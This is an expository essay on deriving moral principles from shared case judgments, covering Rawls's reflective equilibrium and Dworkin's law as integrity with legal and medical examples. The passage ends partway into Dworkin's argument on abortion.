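# Moral principles drawn from shared judgments about cases, and their use on contested cases

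## Case judgments, principles and coherence

Moral philosophers often argue for a general principle by showing that it accounts for verdicts people already share about particular cases. Nearly everyone thinks it is wrong, for example, to punish someone for a crime he did not commit, or to break a promise merely because keeping it has become tedious. A philosopher who finds the principle behind such verdicts can then apply it to questions people disagree about. Some philosophers go further and hold that accounting for the shared verdicts is what justifies the principle, so it needs no deeper proof. Ronald Dworkin, a philosopher of law, and Susan Hurley, who wrote on ethics and practical reasoning, developed two of the fullest versions of this view.

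Drawing moral principles from judgments about cases is attractive partly because there is no better method. If we could derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, we would not need judgments about cases. Knight argues in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that no such derivation is possible, which leaves little choice but to appeal to human judgment in some form.

A case judgment is a verdict on one specific situation, real or imagined, such as "she should have told him". A principle is a general claim about which features of a case count towards a verdict, and how. A case is settled when nearly everyone agrees on the verdict or a court with authority has decided it. It is contested while informed people still disagree.

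The argument then has three steps:

1. Collect the verdicts on settled cases in some area of life.
2. Find the principle that best accounts for them.
3. Apply that principle to the contested case.

Someone who accepts the settled verdicts, and agrees that the principle best accounts for them, has some reason to accept what the principle implies about a case where they had no view or held the opposite one. How strong that reason is depends mostly on what "best accounts for" means, since it can mean several things.

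### An example from medicine

Suppose a patient tells his doctor that he means to kill a particular woman. Nearly everyone judges that the doctor may warn her, and that a doctor may not tell a patient's employer or a merely curious neighbour about the patient's illness.

Two principles could each account for these verdicts. Principle A allows a doctor to breach confidence when doing so is necessary to prevent serious harm to an identifiable person. This covers warning the threatened woman, but not telling the employer or the neighbour. Principle B is narrower, because it allows such a breach only when the patient is the source of the danger, but it leads to the same three verdicts.

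A patient learns that she has a hereditary disease and forbids her doctor to tell her brother, who may also have it. Early treatment would prevent its worst effects. Principle A permits the doctor to tell him, but Principle B does not, because the danger comes from the brother's own genes and his sister did not cause it.

| May the doctor disclose? | Shared verdict | Principle A | Principle B |
|---|---|---|---|
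| To a person the patient threatens to kill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| To the patient's employer | No | No | No |
| To a curious neighbour | No | No | No |
| To a sibling at risk of a hereditary disease | None | Yes | No |

Fit is the degree to which a principle gives the verdicts reached in settled cases. Principles A and B fit equally well, and such ties between rival principles are a persistent problem for the whole approach.

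### Rules and verdicts that correct each other

The best-known statement of the underlying idea comes from outside ethics. In *The New Riddle of Induction*, a 1955 book chapter, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman asked what justifies our rules of inference. We defend a particular deduction by showing that it follows the rules of logic. Goodman thought the rules are justified in turn by their agreement with the inferences people actually make and accept. We amend a rule when it yields an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we give up an inference when it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. He admitted that this looks "flagrantly circular" but replied that the circle is virtuous. Rules and inferences justify each other by being brought into agreement, and neither needs further justification.

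Goodman compared the task to defining a word. A definition of "tree" has to cover what speakers call trees and leave out what they refuse to call trees. Once it does, we can use it to decide cases that usage has left open. We sometimes also let a definition overrule usage, as when we accept a definition of "fish" that excludes whales.

This is very nearly the three-step argument, with settled usage in place of settled verdicts. The comparison makes the argument look a little stronger than it is, though. We can let the definition decide whether a large shrub counts as a tree because the answer matters little. But the brother's health depends on the choice between A and B, and a person who finds a principle's result repugnant has some reason to doubt the principle.

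### Considered judgments

John Rawls had already proposed a procedure of this kind for ethics in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He first described the "competent judges" whose verdicts should count. They have at least ordinary intelligence and know the relevant facts. They look for reasons on both sides, try to allow for their own biases, and can imagine other people's interests as if those interests were their own. Rawls avoided defining these judges by the principles they hold, because it would then be circular to cite their verdicts in support of those principles.

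Even a competent judge has bad days, so Rawls also restricted which verdicts count. A considered judgment, in the usual sense, is one that a person makes calmly, with the facts known and no personal stake. The 1951 list was stricter than that:

- The judge must be safe from any penalty for the verdict, and must not stand to gain by it.
- The case must involve an actual conflict of interests, which excludes hypothetical cases.
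- The judge must have looked into the facts and given everyone concerned a fair hearing.
- The judge must feel certain of the verdict.
- Competent judges at other times and places must have reached the same verdict on similar cases.
- The judge must not have reached the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle, since a principle cannot get an honest test from verdicts it produced.

The demand for agreement excludes the brother's case from the evidence. Rawls imagined judges of whom a third decide one way, a third decide the other way, and the rest cannot say, and he counted none of their verdicts as considered judgments. This suits the three-step argument, which needs evidence from outside the dispute it is meant to resolve. The ban on hypothetical cases is more awkward, because philosophers routinely use invented cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective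 Equilibrium* treats thought experiments such as trolley problems as an ordinary part of the method.

Rawls then looked for an "explication" of the verdicts, meaning a set of principles that a competent person could apply deliberately to the same cases and reach the same verdict on each. He did not claim that the judges had these principles in mind, or that the principles caused their verdicts. He wanted as few principles as possible. In the medical example, a separate rule for each kind of case ("warn people under threat", "don't tell employers", "don't tell neighbours") would fit the settled cases perfectly but would not help the doctor decide the case of the brother.

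Rawls's own example was freedom of thought. The Inquisition defended itself by arguing that heretics increased the number of the damned and so harmed other people's interest in salvation. One of Rawls's proposed principles forbids denying one person's claim for the sake of another's unless evidence makes it reasonable to expect that the first will directly and substantially interfere with the second. The Inquisition had no such evidence, so by this principle its proceedings were unjust. But an institution that suppressed every belief lacking evidence would also be unjust, because holding such a belief need not affect anyone else. Together these results give a rule that Rawls thought was already generally accepted: people may believe what they see fit, "but not at the peril of another".

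Agreement with considered judgments was only one of four grounds Rawls gave for accepting a principle. He also asked whether competent judges would come to accept it after free discussion, and whether it could resolve existing disputes and hard new cases in a way that nearly all of them found acceptable. His example of an existing dispute was punishment. Finally, a principle should sometimes be able to lead people to give up a considered judgment that conflicts with it. For example, people often blame others for traits they could not have helped, then withdraw the blame when someone points out the principle against doing so.

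In the simple version of the three-step argument, a principle that fits the settled cases can be used to decide the contested one, whatever the result. Rawls's requirement about disputes makes the contested case another test of the principle, which he likened to testing whether a scientific theory can predict previously unknown facts. If Principle A lets the doctor tell the brother, and most competent judges still object after discussing it, that counts against A. Rawls's version is more believable than the simple one but weaker, because it doesn't allow a principle to settle a dispute that discussion has failed to settle.

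### Reflective equilibrium, narrow and wide

Rawls called the method reflective equilibrium in his 1971 book on justice. Strictly, the phrase refers to the state someone reaches after adjusting both principles and case judgments until they agree. Philosophers also use it for the procedure and for a theory of what justifies beliefs. A Harvard course handout, *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), separates the three senses.

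In the later version, Rawls relaxed the conditions for a considered judgment, requiring only that the person have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. Judges no longer had to agree. Firm convictions, such as those against religious intolerance and racial discrimination, served as "provisional fixed points", which further reflection could still change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the method in this form is individualist, a way for one philosopher to work out her own views. This matters for anyone who wants to argue from shared verdicts, because two people can follow the method faithfully and reach different conclusions. Some philosophers have since tried to include the public again. One proposal uses only ordinary people's judgments about cases, and not their theories, on the ground that philosophers' principles already influence their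 verdicts, which is the kind of circularity Rawls had worried about earlier.

An equilibrium is narrow if a person has only matched principles to her initial judgments and smoothed out a few irregularities. It is wide if she has also considered rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about subjects such as human psychology or the nature of persons. Rawls wanted the wide kind, but conceded that nobody could survey every possible principle and argument. *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* records that he drew the distinction himself, implicitly in 1971 and explicitly in a later paper. The philosopher Norman Daniels did most to develop it.

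Daniels (1996), in *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics*, first published in 1979, argued that agreement between judgments and principles is not enough to justify either. The judgments may reflect only class, culture, self-interest or historical accident, and a principle that matches them will have the same fault. Background theories are supposed to provide an independent check, so Daniels required that they not rest merely on the same case judgments as the principles they are meant to support.

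The medical example illustrates the requirement. Suppose someone favours Principle B because she thinks that a person who endangers others forfeits some of his own protection. If her only evidence for this theory is that the doctor may warn the threatened woman, she has counted one verdict twice. If her evidence comes from elsewhere, such as cases of self-defence, B gains support. A defender of A might answer with the theory that confidentiality exists to protect patients from gossip and exposure, not to give them a veto over a relative's treatment. Two principles can therefore fit the verdicts equally well without being equally well supported.

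The philosopher Michael DePaul questioned whether the requirement is needed. Daniels wanted it partly to catch principles that match our verdicts by accident. DePaul replied that testing a principle on enough cases would catch them anyway, and that someone who invents background theories to suit her verdicts isn't following the method. He may be right where cases are plentiful, but more cases help only if people have verdicts about them, and people disagree about the contested ones.

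### Support with and without foundations

One reason to accept Principle A is that it accounts for the verdict that the doctor may warn the woman, but we can then ask why we should accept that verdict. If every belief needs support from another belief, these questions never end. Foundationalists end them by holding that some beliefs are justified without support from others. Coherentists deny that support has to run in a single line. On their view, the verdict and the principle support each other, and both draw support from the rest of what a person believes. Coherence in this sense requires more than consistency. "The doctor may warn her" and "copper conducts electricity" are consistent, but neither supports or explains the other.

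Most philosophers read reflective equilibrium as a coherentist method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out a case for a foundationalist reading, which is that a theory, however elegant, has no effect on the outcome until the person reflecting judges it to be right, so her considered judgments seem to have some standing of their own. This would still be a very modest foundationalism, since she might have to give up any of those judgments. The important division in practice is over whether a good principle can overturn a firm verdict, and modest foundationalists and coherentists agree that it can.

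So far coherence has been a relation among all of a person's beliefs, verdicts included. Sayre-McCord (1985), in *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing*, defined a narrower notion that applies to a moral theory by itself. A theory is coherent if it meets three conditions:

- **Consistency:** its principles never give conflicting directions, even in principle.
- **Connectedness:** a path of justification links each principle to all the others, so that none floats free.
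- **Completeness:** it has an answer to every moral question that it recognises as legitimate.

All three concern how the principles relate to one another, not whether they agree with anyone's intuitions. Sayre-McCord pointed out that a theory could satisfy them without yielding a single attractive verdict. "Doctors must tell everything to anyone who asks" is a coherent theory of disclosure, because it never conflicts with itself, has no unconnected parts, and covers every request. But it gives the wrong answer when the employer or the neighbour asks. Fit with case judgments and coherence are separate demands, and an argument from settled cases needs at least some of each.

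The conditions are harder to meet than they look. Suppose a doctor holds two basic principles, "keep patients' secrets" and "prevent serious harm", which conflict in the brother's case. She could add a rule that preventing harm comes first, but if she has no reason for the ranking, nothing else in her theory supports the rule and connectedness fails. If she does have a reason, and it explains why each principle matters as much as it does, that reason is her real first principle. Sayre-McCord concluded that a coherent theory can in effect have only one first principle, as utilitarianism does with its instruction to maximise the good.

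Sayre-McCord thought coherence was a poor thing to demand of the theories people actually use. Even if the correct moral theory is coherent, any theory we build will fall short of it somewhere. Two different coherent theories of the same subject must conflict, because each answers every question and they do not give all the same answers for the same reasons. If our theory is coherent, then, it conflicts with the correct one, whereas a theory that is merely consistent and has gaps might not. He compared this to the time when physicists had evidence for both a wave theory and a particle theory of light. If coherence had been required, they would have had to commit to one theory. Requiring only consistency would have let them keep both, each suitably restricted.

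The argument is valid, but it does not show how badly a theory will guide us, because a theory that errs in one remote case conflicts with the correct theory just as surely as one that errs everywhere. Gaps in a theory are also a problem, since the brother's case may fall into one. However, the three-step argument does not need a complete theory. It needs only a principle that applies to the contested case and does not contradict the person's other principles, and Sayre-McCord's position allows for that. Consistency alone does not settle whether the principle a person uses for medical secrets has any connection with those she uses elsewhere. Dworkin, whom Sayre-McCord names as a vigorous defender of the stronger demand, thought that people have a responsibility to make that connection before they act.

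## Dworkin on the principles that justify settled decisions

Dworkin came to this responsibility through a puzzle about Rawls's method, which lets a person give up a firm conviction so that her other convictions agree better with her principles. In *The Original Position* (1973), Dworkin asked what could justify that. If she is sure that something is unjust, having a tidier theory without that belief seems a poor reason to change her mind.

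In the same essay, Dworkin partly explained what "best accounts for" means. A principle must support the settled judgments as well as account for them, so it needs some moral appeal of its own. If the political judgments people make without reflection all turned out to help keep one social class in power, the principle "favour this class" would account for every one of them, but nobody would conclude that we ought to favour the class. We would begin to distrust the judgments, unless some more respectable principle also fitted them.

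### Two models of moral reasoning

Dworkin described two ways to understand Rawls's method. On the natural model, moral principles belong to an objective reality, and our intuitions are observations of it. He used "intuitions" to mean beliefs we hold because they seem right, such as the belief that slavery is unjust. The philosopher works like a naturalist who reconstructs an animal from fragments of its bones. On the constructive model, she works like a sculptor who finds a pile of bones and carves the animal that best fits them, without assuming that any such animal ever lived. She builds a theory from her intuitions because people have a responsibility to act on consistent principles.

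Dworkin took the constructive model from the way judges handle precedent. A judge who hears the first claim for invasion of privacy looks for principles that would justify the earlier decisions and also decide the new claim. He builds on those decisions because he thinks courts should be consistent with what they have already done, and he need not think that the decisions revealed moral truths.

The models differ most over an intuition that doesn't fit a person's other beliefs. Dworkin imagined an official who thinks it unjust to punish attempted murder as severely as murder, but also thinks that guilt depends on what a person intended and not on what happened. The official can find no principles that allow both beliefs. On the natural model he should keep both and trust that some principle reconciles them, just as an astronomer keeps sound observations that nobody can explain yet. On the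 constructive model he must stop acting on one of the beliefs, even if he hopes to find a better theory one day.

Dworkin argues that an official should set aside a belief he can't reconcile with his principles, though he doesn't have to decide that the belief is false. Dworkin's reasons concern what officials owe the people under their power. If officials act only on a public theory, other people can predict, challenge and compare their decisions. An official who can appeal to a special intuition whenever his principles give an unwelcome answer may be hiding prejudice or self-interest, perhaps even from himself.

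Dworkin thought that only the constructive model made sense of reflective equilibrium. The natural model treats moral convictions as observations, so dropping one to improve the theory would be "cooking the evidence". Scientists do reject some observations, but they have to explain the error, as the laws of optics explain a mirage. A person who drops a conviction for the sake of a neater theory has no comparable explanation. Reflective equilibrium also starts from the convictions that a particular group shares. That is acceptable for a community that needs common principles to live by, but someone who regards her convictions as observations should object to leaving some out merely because her neighbours lack them.

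The comparison with science is a little unfair to the natural model. We know that self-interest, anger and haste distort moral judgment, and Rawls designed his conditions on considered judgments to screen out such errors. Scientists also discount a measurement that conflicts with a well-tested theory before they know what went wrong. So a believer in moral observation has more room to revise than Dworkin allowed.

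The constructive model has a different weakness, which is that its reasons apply best to officials. Dworkin said that people in general have a responsibility to be consistent, then fell back on the claim that at least officials do. The doctor deciding whether to tell her patient's brother about the hereditary disease is somewhere between an official and an ordinary person. She is not a judge, but she has power over other people's secrets, and patients have an interest in knowing in advance how she will use it.

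### Hercules and the pull of past decisions

Dworkin worked out the legal side of this in "Hard Cases" (1975). A hard case is one that no existing rule clearly decides. He imagined Hercules, a judge with superhuman powers who could find the principles that best justify an entire legal system, from the constitution down to the details of accident law. Real judges can manage only a small part of this. According to "Natural Law Revisited" (1982), they try to justify the decisions that seem most relevant, and should look further if the rest of the law might contradict them.

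*The Holistic Theory of Precedent* (Capps, 2026) uses Dworkin's terms for two ways a past decision can matter to a new case. Enactment force is the decision's authority over the cases its ruling covers, and gravitational force is its influence on cases outside the ruling. Suppose a court holds that a doctor may warn a woman a patient has threatened to kill. The decision's enactment force protects the next doctor who gives such a warning. If the decision also helps the doctor who wants to tell the brother about his sister's disease, it does so through its gravitational force.

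Dworkin attributed this wider influence to the fairness of treating like cases alike, and so he confined it to decisions about people's rights. Gur (2018), in *Ronald Dworkin and the Curious Case of the Floodgates Argument*, explains that arguments of principle, in Dworkin's narrow sense, appeal to rights, while arguments of policy appeal to a goal of the whole community. If a government subsidises aircraft manufacturers to strengthen national defence, shipbuilders cannot claim a subsidy merely because they would be useful too. But if a court has ordered one careless driver to pay for the harm he caused, the next victim of careless driving can fairly complain if the court rejects her claim without a reason.

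No attractive set of principles will justify everything that courts have done. Hercules therefore needs a theory of mistakes, a principled account of which settled decisions he may set aside and what follows when he does. According to Capps, Dworkin allowed him to call a decision a mistake only if doing so justifies the whole record better than treating every decision as correct would. Hercules can't discard a decision just because it blocks the result he wants. A mistaken decision loses its gravitational force, so nobody may argue from it by analogy, but lower courts must still follow a higher court's mistaken ruling in the cases it covers.

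Dworkin used a rule about lawyers to illustrate the drawback. Suppose courts have always refused to let clients sue lawyers for negligence, although they let people sue doctors and accountants. A judge thinks this unjust. Others defend the rule by arguing that lawyers owe their duties to the court, or to justice in the abstract, so it would be unfair to make them answer to clients as well. If the judge accepts that principle, he makes the law coherent but puts into it something he believes is wrong. If he rejects it, he has to say that his predecessors acted without principle, and he treats the lawyer who loses today worse than every lawyer before him. Dworkin's judge must decide which flaw is greater and be prepared to handle other lines of precedent in the same way.

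Shared moral verdicts have no enactment force, so a person who concludes that a common verdict about promises is wrong is not obliged to keep obeying it. This makes it easier to reject a verdict as a mistake in ethics than in law, and the demand for a stronger overall justification is almost the only check on doing so. That demand may not be enough where the whole record is morally bad. Dyzenhaus (2022), in *Dworkin and Unjust Law*, describes the objection that judges in a wicked legal system would have to apply its repugnant ideology, which led Dworkin to change his account of the law's authority.

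### Fit, justification and integrity

To explain how a judge can be creative and still bound by the past, Dworkin imagined novelists who write a book in turns. Each tries to make the whole novel as good as it can be, so each has to decide what the story so far is about. A writer who inherits the opening of *A Christmas Carol* might think that Scrooge is wicked by nature, or that a greedy society has corrupted a good man. If the chapters about his youth show that he was once kind, she can't choose the first reading. If both readings fit, she will pick the one that makes the better book, and her choice will probably depend on what she thinks real people are like. Sometimes she can keep the more revealing reading only by treating a few incidents as an earlier writer's mistakes, and she has to judge whether the reading is good enough to justify that.

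*Law's Empire*, Dworkin's 1986 book, applies two tests of this kind to legal principles. One is fit, and the other, which he called justification, is how good the principle is as a matter of political morality. The course notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 5 Dworkin, selections from Law's Empire* add a question under justification, whether the principle would give acceptable results in future cases. This question brings Dworkin close to Rawls, who also let a contested case count against the principle used to decide it.

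He called the theory "law as integrity". On this theory, judges should treat the law, as far as they can, as if a single author, "the community personified", had created all of it from one coherent view of justice and fairness. This requires more than giving the same verdict on the same facts. A court that holds doctors liable for carelessness needs a reason to excuse lawyers, even if the facts of their cases differ.

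Integrity can also require a judge to apply principles she would not have chosen. Waldron (2019), in *The Rise and Decline of Integrity*, describes integrity as a concern that the law remain true to its existing commitments even when they are arguably unjust. Dworkin's example was a judge who believes in consumers' rights but finds that a long, unbroken series of decisions has favoured the makers of defective products. She may have to concede that the law of her jurisdiction has rejected her view. The judge who dislikes the rule about lawyers has a stronger position, because the decisions about doctors and accountants already support him.

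### A mother's claim for shock

The main worked example in *Law's Empire* is an English case, McLoughlin v O'Brian. In 1973 a road accident killed Mrs McLoughlin's young daughter and badly injured other members of her family. Mrs McLoughlin was at home, about two miles away. About two hours later a neighbour told her about the accident and took her to the hospital, where she learned of the death and saw the others. She suffered severe shock and sued the drivers responsible. Courts had already awarded damages for shock to people at the scene of an accident, but according to MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody had tested a claim for shock suffered away from the scene and after the accident.

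Dworkin had Hercules consider six principles that might justify the earlier decisions:

| Candidate principle | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| People have a right to damages only for physical injury | Fails on fit, since courts had already awarded damages for shock |
| People have a right to damages for shock suffered at the scene, but not later | Fits, but gives no moral reason for the line it draws |
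| People may recover when this would lower the overall cost of accidents | May fit, but is a policy unless people have a right to the cheaper arrangement |
| People have a right to damages for every injury that carelessness directly causes, however unlikely | Fits the shock cases, but fails on fit if courts have refused damages for unforeseeable physical injuries |
| People have a right to damages for injuries that the careless person could reasonably have foreseen | Survives |
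| The same, unless the damages would be ruinous and out of proportion to the fault | Survives |

The rule about shock at the scene fails even though no rival fits the precedents better. It fits them by restating them. If a driver can foresee a mother's distress at the hospital as easily as at the roadside, a delay of two hours and a distance of two miles make no obvious difference to what he owes her. A defender could say that courts need a clear line, but in Dworkin's terms that is an argument of policy rather than principle.

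To choose between the two remaining principles, Hercules looks at a wider range of accident law. If both still fit well enough, he asks which is more just. He must decide whether a careless driver should bear the whole loss even if it ruins him, or whether the victims should bear some of it. His answer depends on his views about responsibility, and perhaps on whether drivers can insure themselves. Mrs McLoughlin wins on either principle unless the damages would be ruinous, and the House of Lords decided in her favour.

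In 1982 Dworkin had compared a different pair, foreseeability and the rule that only people who were themselves in physical danger may recover damages. He supposed that both fitted the shock cases well enough. A judge could then prefer foreseeability because it better respects the rights that injured people have apart from the law.

Opponents of such claims feared crowded courts, higher insurance costs and fraud. Dworkin thought judges should never decide a common-law claim on grounds of policy, but he held that they could, consistently with this view, refuse some kinds of claim because these would swamp the courts. Gur argues that the two positions conflict. He also thinks the ban on policy goes too far, since civil cases always involve some tension between principle and policy. He still thinks judges should start with a presumption against the argument about swamped courts.

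The law's later development is awkward for Dworkin. *The New English Approach to Emotional Distress*, a commentary on the case, read the House of Lords as adopting a pure foreseeability test. Matthews (2009) reads the same decision as rejecting foreseeability as a sufficient ground, a rejection the House confirmed in Alcock, a case about relatives of victims of the Hillsborough football stadium disaster. Lord Hoffmann later remarked that in this area of law "the search for principle was called off in Alcock".

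Dworkin could reply that judges were wrong to limit the foreseeability principle, and that Hercules would treat some of the later limits as mistakes. But each new limit makes the principle fit past decisions less well, and eventually it may not fit well enough. In 1973 Dworkin himself expected that no appealing set of principles would support all our convictions. He advised giving up some convictions and accepting principles that had at first seemed too harsh.

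### How much fit is enough

Dworkin suggested that a judge might use a rough threshold. Any principle that fits the record decently passes, and the judge then chooses the most just of those, without trying to measure which fits best. Even a rough threshold is difficult to set, because the judge must decide how many decisions a principle may treat as mistakes, whether recent decisions count for more than old ones, and whether a principle must fit the reasons that judges gave or only the results they reached. The theory that accident law exists to reduce the total cost of accidents, for example, might match many results without appearing in the judges' opinions, so whether it passes could depend on whether a principle must fit the reasons too.

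He also warned against treating the threshold as fixed. If one principle is far more just than its rivals, a judge may apply a less demanding test of fit to it. That makes fit a weaker check on the judge's own politics, since she can lower the threshold for the principles she likes most. Dworkin answered that fit and justification are parts of a single judgment about which picture of the legal past is more attractive overall, and that a judge has to regard her way of weighing them as right in principle, not just convenient today. He admitted that this leaves plenty of room for self-deception.

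There are still good reasons to demand a fair amount of fit. In law, a principle that ignores most past decisions is unfair to the people who lost under them. In ethics, the purpose of the constructive model is to find principles that a community can regard as its own, which rules out a principle that contradicts most of the community's firm convictions. Demanding perfect fit would be a mistake, though, because it favours rules like the one about shock at the scene, which match every precedent by repeating it.

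The legal philosopher John Finnis doubted that fit and moral appeal can be measured on a common scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretation and Coherence in Legal Reasoning* reports his view that judges can look for good answers and avoid bad ones, but should not expect a uniquely correct one. Dworkin continued to believe that there are right answers. But he conceded that judges who start from his theory will disagree at some point, and he denied having devised "an algorithm for the courtroom". He said that no computer program based on his arguments could turn the facts and the past decisions into a verdict that everyone would accept.

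Principle A, which lets the doctor tell the brother, and Principle B, which does not, fit the settled verdicts equally well. A follower of Dworkin would therefore ask which gives the better account of why confidentiality matters, and people who agree on every settled verdict can disagree about that. The settled verdicts help by ruling out many other principles, but choosing between these two requires a moral judgment.

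Hurley and others have taken law as integrity to be a coherence theory. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz doubted that Dworkin held such a theory. (Raz and Cass Sunstein also opposed coherence as an aim for judges, which is a separate matter.) For Raz, the law is more coherent when the principles behind it are more unified. Hercules looks for the principles that best justify the record, and there might be several unrelated ones. Raz's doubt is reasonable if we consider only the tests of fit and justification, since neither explicitly requires unity. It is harder to reconcile with the image of a single author, and harder still with Dworkin's last major book.

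### Putting numbers on gravitational force

Capps gives a more exact account of Dworkin's metaphor of gravitational force. On Capps's view, a judge respects a precedent by assuming that its ruling is correct and asking what else she would then believe. He models this with Bayesian updating, a standard rule for revising degrees of belief. When someone learns that a proposition is true, she rules out every possibility in which it is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest proportionally until they add up to 1.

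His example concerns the right to sue federal officials in the United States. In Bivens (1971), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment itself allows people to sue over unconstitutional searches. A hypothetical judge must decide a claim under the Third Amendment, which restricts the quartering of soldiers in private homes. She doubts that either amendment allows such suits, but thinks that if one does, the other probably does too.

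| Which amendments allow suits? | Both | Fourth only | Third only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her belief before Bivens | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Her belief after Bivens | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

Capps's belief that the Third Amendment allows suits rises from 0.15 to 0.67, so she should let the claim proceed, although the ruling in Bivens did not mention quartering. In Egbert (2022), the Court held that the First Amendment does not allow suits for retaliation against speech. When Capps adds that ruling, her belief drops to 0.20 and she should dismiss the claim.

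The result depends heavily on what the judge believed beforehand. Suppose a colleague also gave the Fourth Amendment claim a 0.15 chance, but thought searches were a special case, with 0.02 on "both" and 0.13 on "Fourth only". After Bivens, his belief in the Third Amendment claim is only about 0.13. The two judges accept the same precedent, reason correctly from it and reach opposite results. Capps sees this as a point in favour of his theory, because it explains how judges can disagree in good faith about the reach of a precedent. It also weakens the hope that settled cases will resolve moral disputes.

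Capps disagrees with Dworkin about mistaken precedents. Dworkin held that when a lower court must follow a precedent it thinks wrong, the precedent keeps its enactment force but loses its gravitational force. Capps thinks it keeps both, so a judge must reason from even a ruling she rejects when deciding cases it does not cover. His theory also leaves open whether legal reasoning is moral reasoning, so it can be accepted by legal positivists, who deny that what the law is depends on what it ought to be. As evidence for his theory, Capps points out that judges constantly argue by analogy from precedents whose rulings do not cover the case before them. This counts against theories that recognize only enactment force, but it gives weaker support to the Bayesian details of his theory, which he presents as an ideal, not a description of how judges think.

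In ethics, complete certainty about a settled verdict would rule out a theory of mistakes. Capps considers a version in which a precedent raises the judge's belief in its ruling to between 0.5 and 1, depending on how plausible she found the ruling before, but rejects this version for law. In the Bivens example, it brings the judge's belief in the Third Amendment claim to only 0.41, and she dismisses the claim. This version suits moral verdicts better, because even a verdict that nearly everyone shares may be wrong.

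### From law to morality

In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011) Dworkin extended his method from law to all values. Hurka (2011) describes the method in a review of the book, *Ronald Dworkin, Justice for Hedgehogs*. We decide what area of life an idea belongs to, identify the values that area serves, and choose the understanding of the idea that best realises them. If liberty meant the freedom to do whatever one likes, every tax would reduce it. Dworkin looked for an understanding of liberty that makes it worth having and fits the best understanding of equality, and he concluded that the two cannot really conflict. He made similar claims about democracy, and about living well and meeting one's duties to others, and he called this general thesis the unity of value.

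By now Dworkin was defending moral truth, which the constructive model had neither affirmed nor denied. *Ronald Dworkin's Criticism of John Rawls' Political Constructivism* (Santos, 2025) traces this change. Dworkin did not return to the natural model, because he did not think that we observe moral facts. In his view, a moral judgment is true because there is a good moral case for it, and that case consists of further moral judgments. We cannot check the whole set of moral judgments from outside morality. Dworkin held that even the claim that no moral judgments are true is a moral claim that needs moral support.

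Dworkin starts from the idea that nothing is "barely" good or wrong. If an experience is good, something about it makes it good, so a moral judgment always needs further reasons. Hurka replies that this holds for particular cases but not always for general principles. A particular experience may be good because it is pleasant, but nothing further may explain why pleasure is good. "Pleasure is good" could then be true without support from any other moral judgment.

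Dworkin's method can withstand this objection better than his theory of truth can. Even if some principles are barely true, someone who doubts one still needs a reason to accept it, and Hurka allows that its coherence with other judgments may be the only reason we can offer. Dworkin would have to give up the claim that mutual support makes moral judgments true, but he could still hold that we have to argue for them by relating them to one another.

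Hurka's point about evolution is more serious. Dworkin held that the evolutionary origins of our moral beliefs do not discredit them, because the beliefs' coherence shows that they are true. But beliefs with no credibility of their own could cohere perfectly and still be false. If coherence can only add to credibility that beliefs already have, and their origins remove that credibility, the defence fails. A follower of Dworkin should probably accept that convictions need some initial credibility, as his 1973 demand for principles with independent appeal already suggests. She can then ask why natural selection should discredit a conviction against cruelty any more than it discredits our ability to count. This answer is not decisive. The usual reply is that counting correctly helped our ancestors survive whether or not they had any moral beliefs, while it is much less clear that getting morality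 right did.

Hurka also asks how far the demand for unity should reach. Dworkin grants that a Medici prince who gains culture and pleasure by killing and betraying people may have a good life, but denies that he lives well, since living well includes acting morally. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick would have said that the prince chose well for himself and badly by others, and that these are separate questions. Dworkin's method requires us to unify ideas within one area of life, but, as Hurka says, it doesn't specify what counts as one area. The best reply is that the prince has to decide what to do, and two separate systems with opposite conclusions leave him without an answer. This explains why we would want a unified view but doesn't prove that one exists.

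Finally, Hurka wonders what interpretation adds to Dworkin's arguments on particular questions. Dworkin argued that intending harm is worse than merely foreseeing it because the person who intends it uses another's body without permission. Someone who throws a man in front of a train to stop it uses him, while someone who diverts the train towards him does not. Hurka objects that "using" a person here just means intending to affect him as a means, so the defence repeats the principle in other words. The defence can avoid this if we say that a plan uses a man when it would fail without him there. Without the man, the thrower's plan would fail, but the diverter's would work just as well. This test doesn't refer to intention, so it gives the principle some independent support, though the two may not agree in every case.

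## Dworkin's arguments on abortion and assisted suicide

Hurka's question about what interpretation adds is easier to answer for disputes that Dworkin argued from start to finish, as he did for abortion in a book and for assisted suicide in a brief to the United States Supreme Court.

### The verdicts behind the abortion debate

Most people describe the abortion debate as a dispute about whether a fetus is a person with a right to life. Dworkin (1993), in *Life's Dominion*, argued that this description is wrong, because it doesn't match the verdicts that people on either side reach about particular abortions. He started from verdicts such as these:

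- Most opponents of abortion would permit it to save the woman's life.
- Many opponents would also permit it after rape.
- Most defenders of legal abortion think that even an early abortion is a serious moral matter.
- Nearly everyone thinks that a late abortion is worse than an early one.

These verdicts are settled only in a loose sense. The Catholic Church officially rejects abortion even to save the woman's life, though Dworkin thought few devout Catholics agree. But he was trying to explain what each side believes, so he needed only verdicts that are common on that side.

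If an early fetus is a person with a full right to life, a doctor who performs an abortion to save the woman kills one innocent person to save another, which Dworkin took to be clearly wrong. After a rape, the fetus would have to die for someone else's crime. If instead the fetus has no rights, and only rights and interests matter, it is easy to explain why abortion is acceptable in these two cases, but an early abortion should trouble people no more than contraception does. Neither theory easily explains why most people think abortion is worse early in the second trimester than early in the first, since the fetus can't feel anything until well after both.

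| Verdict | The fetus has a full right to life | The fetus has no rights, and only rights and interests matter | Human life has intrinsic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion is permissible to save the woman's life | Hard to explain | Explained | Explained |
| Abortion is permissible after rape | Hard to explain | Explained | Explained |
| Even an early abortion is serious | Explained | Not explained | Explained |
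| A late abortion is worse than an early one | Not explained | Explained only once the fetus can feel | Explained |

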